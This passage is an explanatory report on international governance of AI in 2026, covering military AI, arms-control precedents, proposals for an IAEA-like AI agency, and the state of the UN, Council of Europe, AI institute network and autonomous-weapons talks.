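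Military AI is harder to assign to a single step. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) begins with a missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, and a Military Times investigation blamed a targeting failure. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much the software contributed to such a mistake and how much the people using it did. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), it is still unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has killed anyone in battle. These weapons therefore belong at either the second or the third step.

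### A second Asilomar

Shaw and colleagues want restraint now because they expect it to become harder once companies have released a model or nuclear planners have come to rely on it. They concede that AI is a poor fit for traditional arms treaties, which limit things inspectors can count, such as missiles. AI may matter more because of the systems it changes, such as software that helps leaders interpret a warning of attack. Existing treaties have not taken up the subject, and in 2026 negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft final document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference.

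That April, the authors' research centre brought more than a hundred people from AI companies, governments and universities to Pacific Grove, the Californian town where the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA met. The meeting began what they call an Asilomar process for AI, which focuses on nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers then published seven principles, one of which is that people must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Several leading AI companies and some states have endorsed the process, and a second conference is due in April 2027.

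The original Asilomar conference, in 1975, had advantages that this process lacks. The pause before it covered specific experiments, and research agencies enforced the rules that followed. A company cannot tell from a principle such as "AI must protect human survival" which model to hold back. Investors and customers pay for most advanced AI, so a research agency has little power over it. The process more closely resembles the 2015 statement on gene editing, which had a broad aim and no comparable means of enforcement. But it deals directly with weapons, which the 1975 conference left out.

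### Lessons from five security agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons in five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries agree which weapons and sensitive goods to control.

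Papers that apply this record to AI mainly conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification. The cases support this, but inspectors often did not make the first discovery. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ programme, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA's inspectors could then confirm and report Iran's breach, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could have done the same in the Soviet case.

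Verification can also collapse when relations between the parties break down. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could fully check the other's compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

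Wasil and colleagues also conclude that an AI agreement must be able to adapt, and they warn against relying on consensus. Russia has used the consensus rule in the Wassenaar Arrangement to obstruct updates to the control lists, so other members have made their own controls outside the arrangement. They cannot expel Russia, because that would also require consensus. The need for consensus has delayed the seabed mining code as well.

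A third lesson is that sharing a technology's benefits encourages countries to join. This helped the IAEA attract members, but shared technology also helped India towards its first nuclear test. Sharing advanced AI could be riskier still, because inspectors can visit a reactor, but a country that receives a model can secretly copy it.

### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used the most powerful ones. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the following month that he favoured the idea. Wasil and colleagues describe other proposals, in which an international body would set standards, detect unauthorised AI development or certify national regulators.

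An AI inspectorate could not rely on audits like the IAEA's, which can detect a theft of plutonium because the store then holds less. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a country could also change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors left.

One suggested alternative is to monitor computer chips, because a few companies control important stages of chip production. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power, and countries that lose access to chips try harder to make their own.

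The nuclear powers accepted the IAEA partly because it would mostly inspect other countries. But an AI agency would have to inspect the two most powerful countries from the start, because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls how disputes over inspection can limit an agreement. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were divided over how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow each year. The Soviets would accept three and the Americans wanted seven. That summer they agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad. When governments cannot agree on how to verify a complete ban, they may still agree to a partial one that they can verify.

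### Waiting for a warning

Many people who work on AI governance expect governments to accept strict international rules only after a "warning shot", an event alarming enough to make the danger obvious but short of a global catastrophe. They usually cite Chernobyl as an example.

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before it did harm, as they did with nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers, but those bans required them to give up little. The argument that governments act only after harm occurs is stronger for rules that demand more of them. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production only after scientists had measured damage to the ozone layer.

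A warning does not guarantee action, as Three Mile Island and the influenza pandemics showed. AI also has no agency like the one governments could turn to after Chernobyl, and responsibility may be harder to establish. If an AI system shut down a power grid, investigators might have to decide whether the fault lay with the model, the company running it or someone who had misused it. The source of the Hugging Face breach was clear, and no treaty had followed by early December 2026, though even the Chernobyl conventions took five months.

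### The case against limits on AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the power that AI could give a state. Hochberg, in *Artificial intelligence arms control*, adds that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for both its economy and war. He acknowledges that these systems are developing "a mind of their own" and that this is a reason to control their spread. The history of early weapons bans mostly supports the sceptics' premise, because states kept to those bans best when they gave up little by doing so.

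AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and Scharre and Lamberth agree that this makes a ban on all military AI impractical. They compare it to asking the armies of the late nineteenth century to do without industry. But states did try to limit particular industrial weapons, such as submarines and gas shells. They could easily define a submarine, but the limits failed because of how the weapons worked in war. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think states may be able to limit specific military uses of AI, and that early rules work better when they target a weapon's intended purpose. Such rules can outlast changes in technology, but outsiders often cannot tell what a weapon's owner intends.

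Commercial value is a further obstacle. CFCs were valuable too, but their makers could hope to sell substitutes. A company that had to stop developing its most capable AI would have no obvious substitute to sell, though limits on particular uses would cost it less.

AI also changes faster than treaties do. AI companies release new models every few months, while even the Montreal Protocol's quick adjustments take six months to become binding after governments agree on them.

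### What exists in December 2026

There are four main international efforts, which the table scores on the same seven features as the older arrangements.

| Effort | Scope set by | Fast changes | Staff and money | Standing science advice | Verification | Penalties for outsiders | Cheap to obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Activity | Yes | Part | Yes | No | No | Yes |
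| Council of Europe convention | Activity | No | Part | No | Part | No | Yes |
| Network of national AI institutes | Activity | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Undecided | No | Part | No | No | No | No rules yet |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confines both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 members serve for three years and publish an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The UN must support both bodies from existing resources and voluntary donations. The Assembly can change these terms without ratification, but the terms place no limits on what governments or companies do with AI.

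The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its first report, in July 2026, that by the time the evidence on AI is clear it may be too late to act, which is Collingridge's dilemma (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* treats scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity as precedents, and argues that such bodies need scientific independence and political legitimacy. The AI panel's findings do not need UN approval, which protects its independence. But while the ozone panels advise parties that can tighten binding limits, the AI panel reports to a meeting that lasts at most two days a year and, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lacks the legal authority to turn discussion into action.

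The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must seek agreement on priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments still disagree on what form any institutions should take. The Inquirer quotes an American representative, who objected to the panel, as saying the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence. China wants to build an alternative set of institutions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026). At a review due in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

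The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a binding framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States was among the first to sign. The convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies mainly to public authorities, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and exempts national defence. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Parties must report on what they have done to implement it, and any amendment needs every party's acceptance.

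The network of national AI institutes does more technical work. Nine countries and the European Union founded it in November 2024 to improve and compare ways of testing advanced models, and its members have since run joint tests. China was not a founder. The network can change its methods quickly because it is not based on a treaty, but the institutes often depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

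### The autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

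Most governments support some new rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 voted for a General Assembly resolution that noted calls to act urgently on this approach, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But Creutz lists the United States, Israel and Russia as the leading opponents of new binding rules. China says it favours a treaty when "conditions are mature" and continues to develop the weapons.

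The 2026 deadline passed without a treaty or even a commitment to negotiate one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed formal negotiations. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the biological weapons talks, said "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

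The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, while *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent from the same forum, but armies gave up little by accepting it. They would give up more by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons, because an autonomous drone can keep attacking when an enemy jams its radio link and can reduce the number of soldiers at risk. The American government highly values the freedom to use such weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

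Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one in another forum that doesn't require consensus, as they did for landmines. But the largest military powers stayed out of the landmine treaty.
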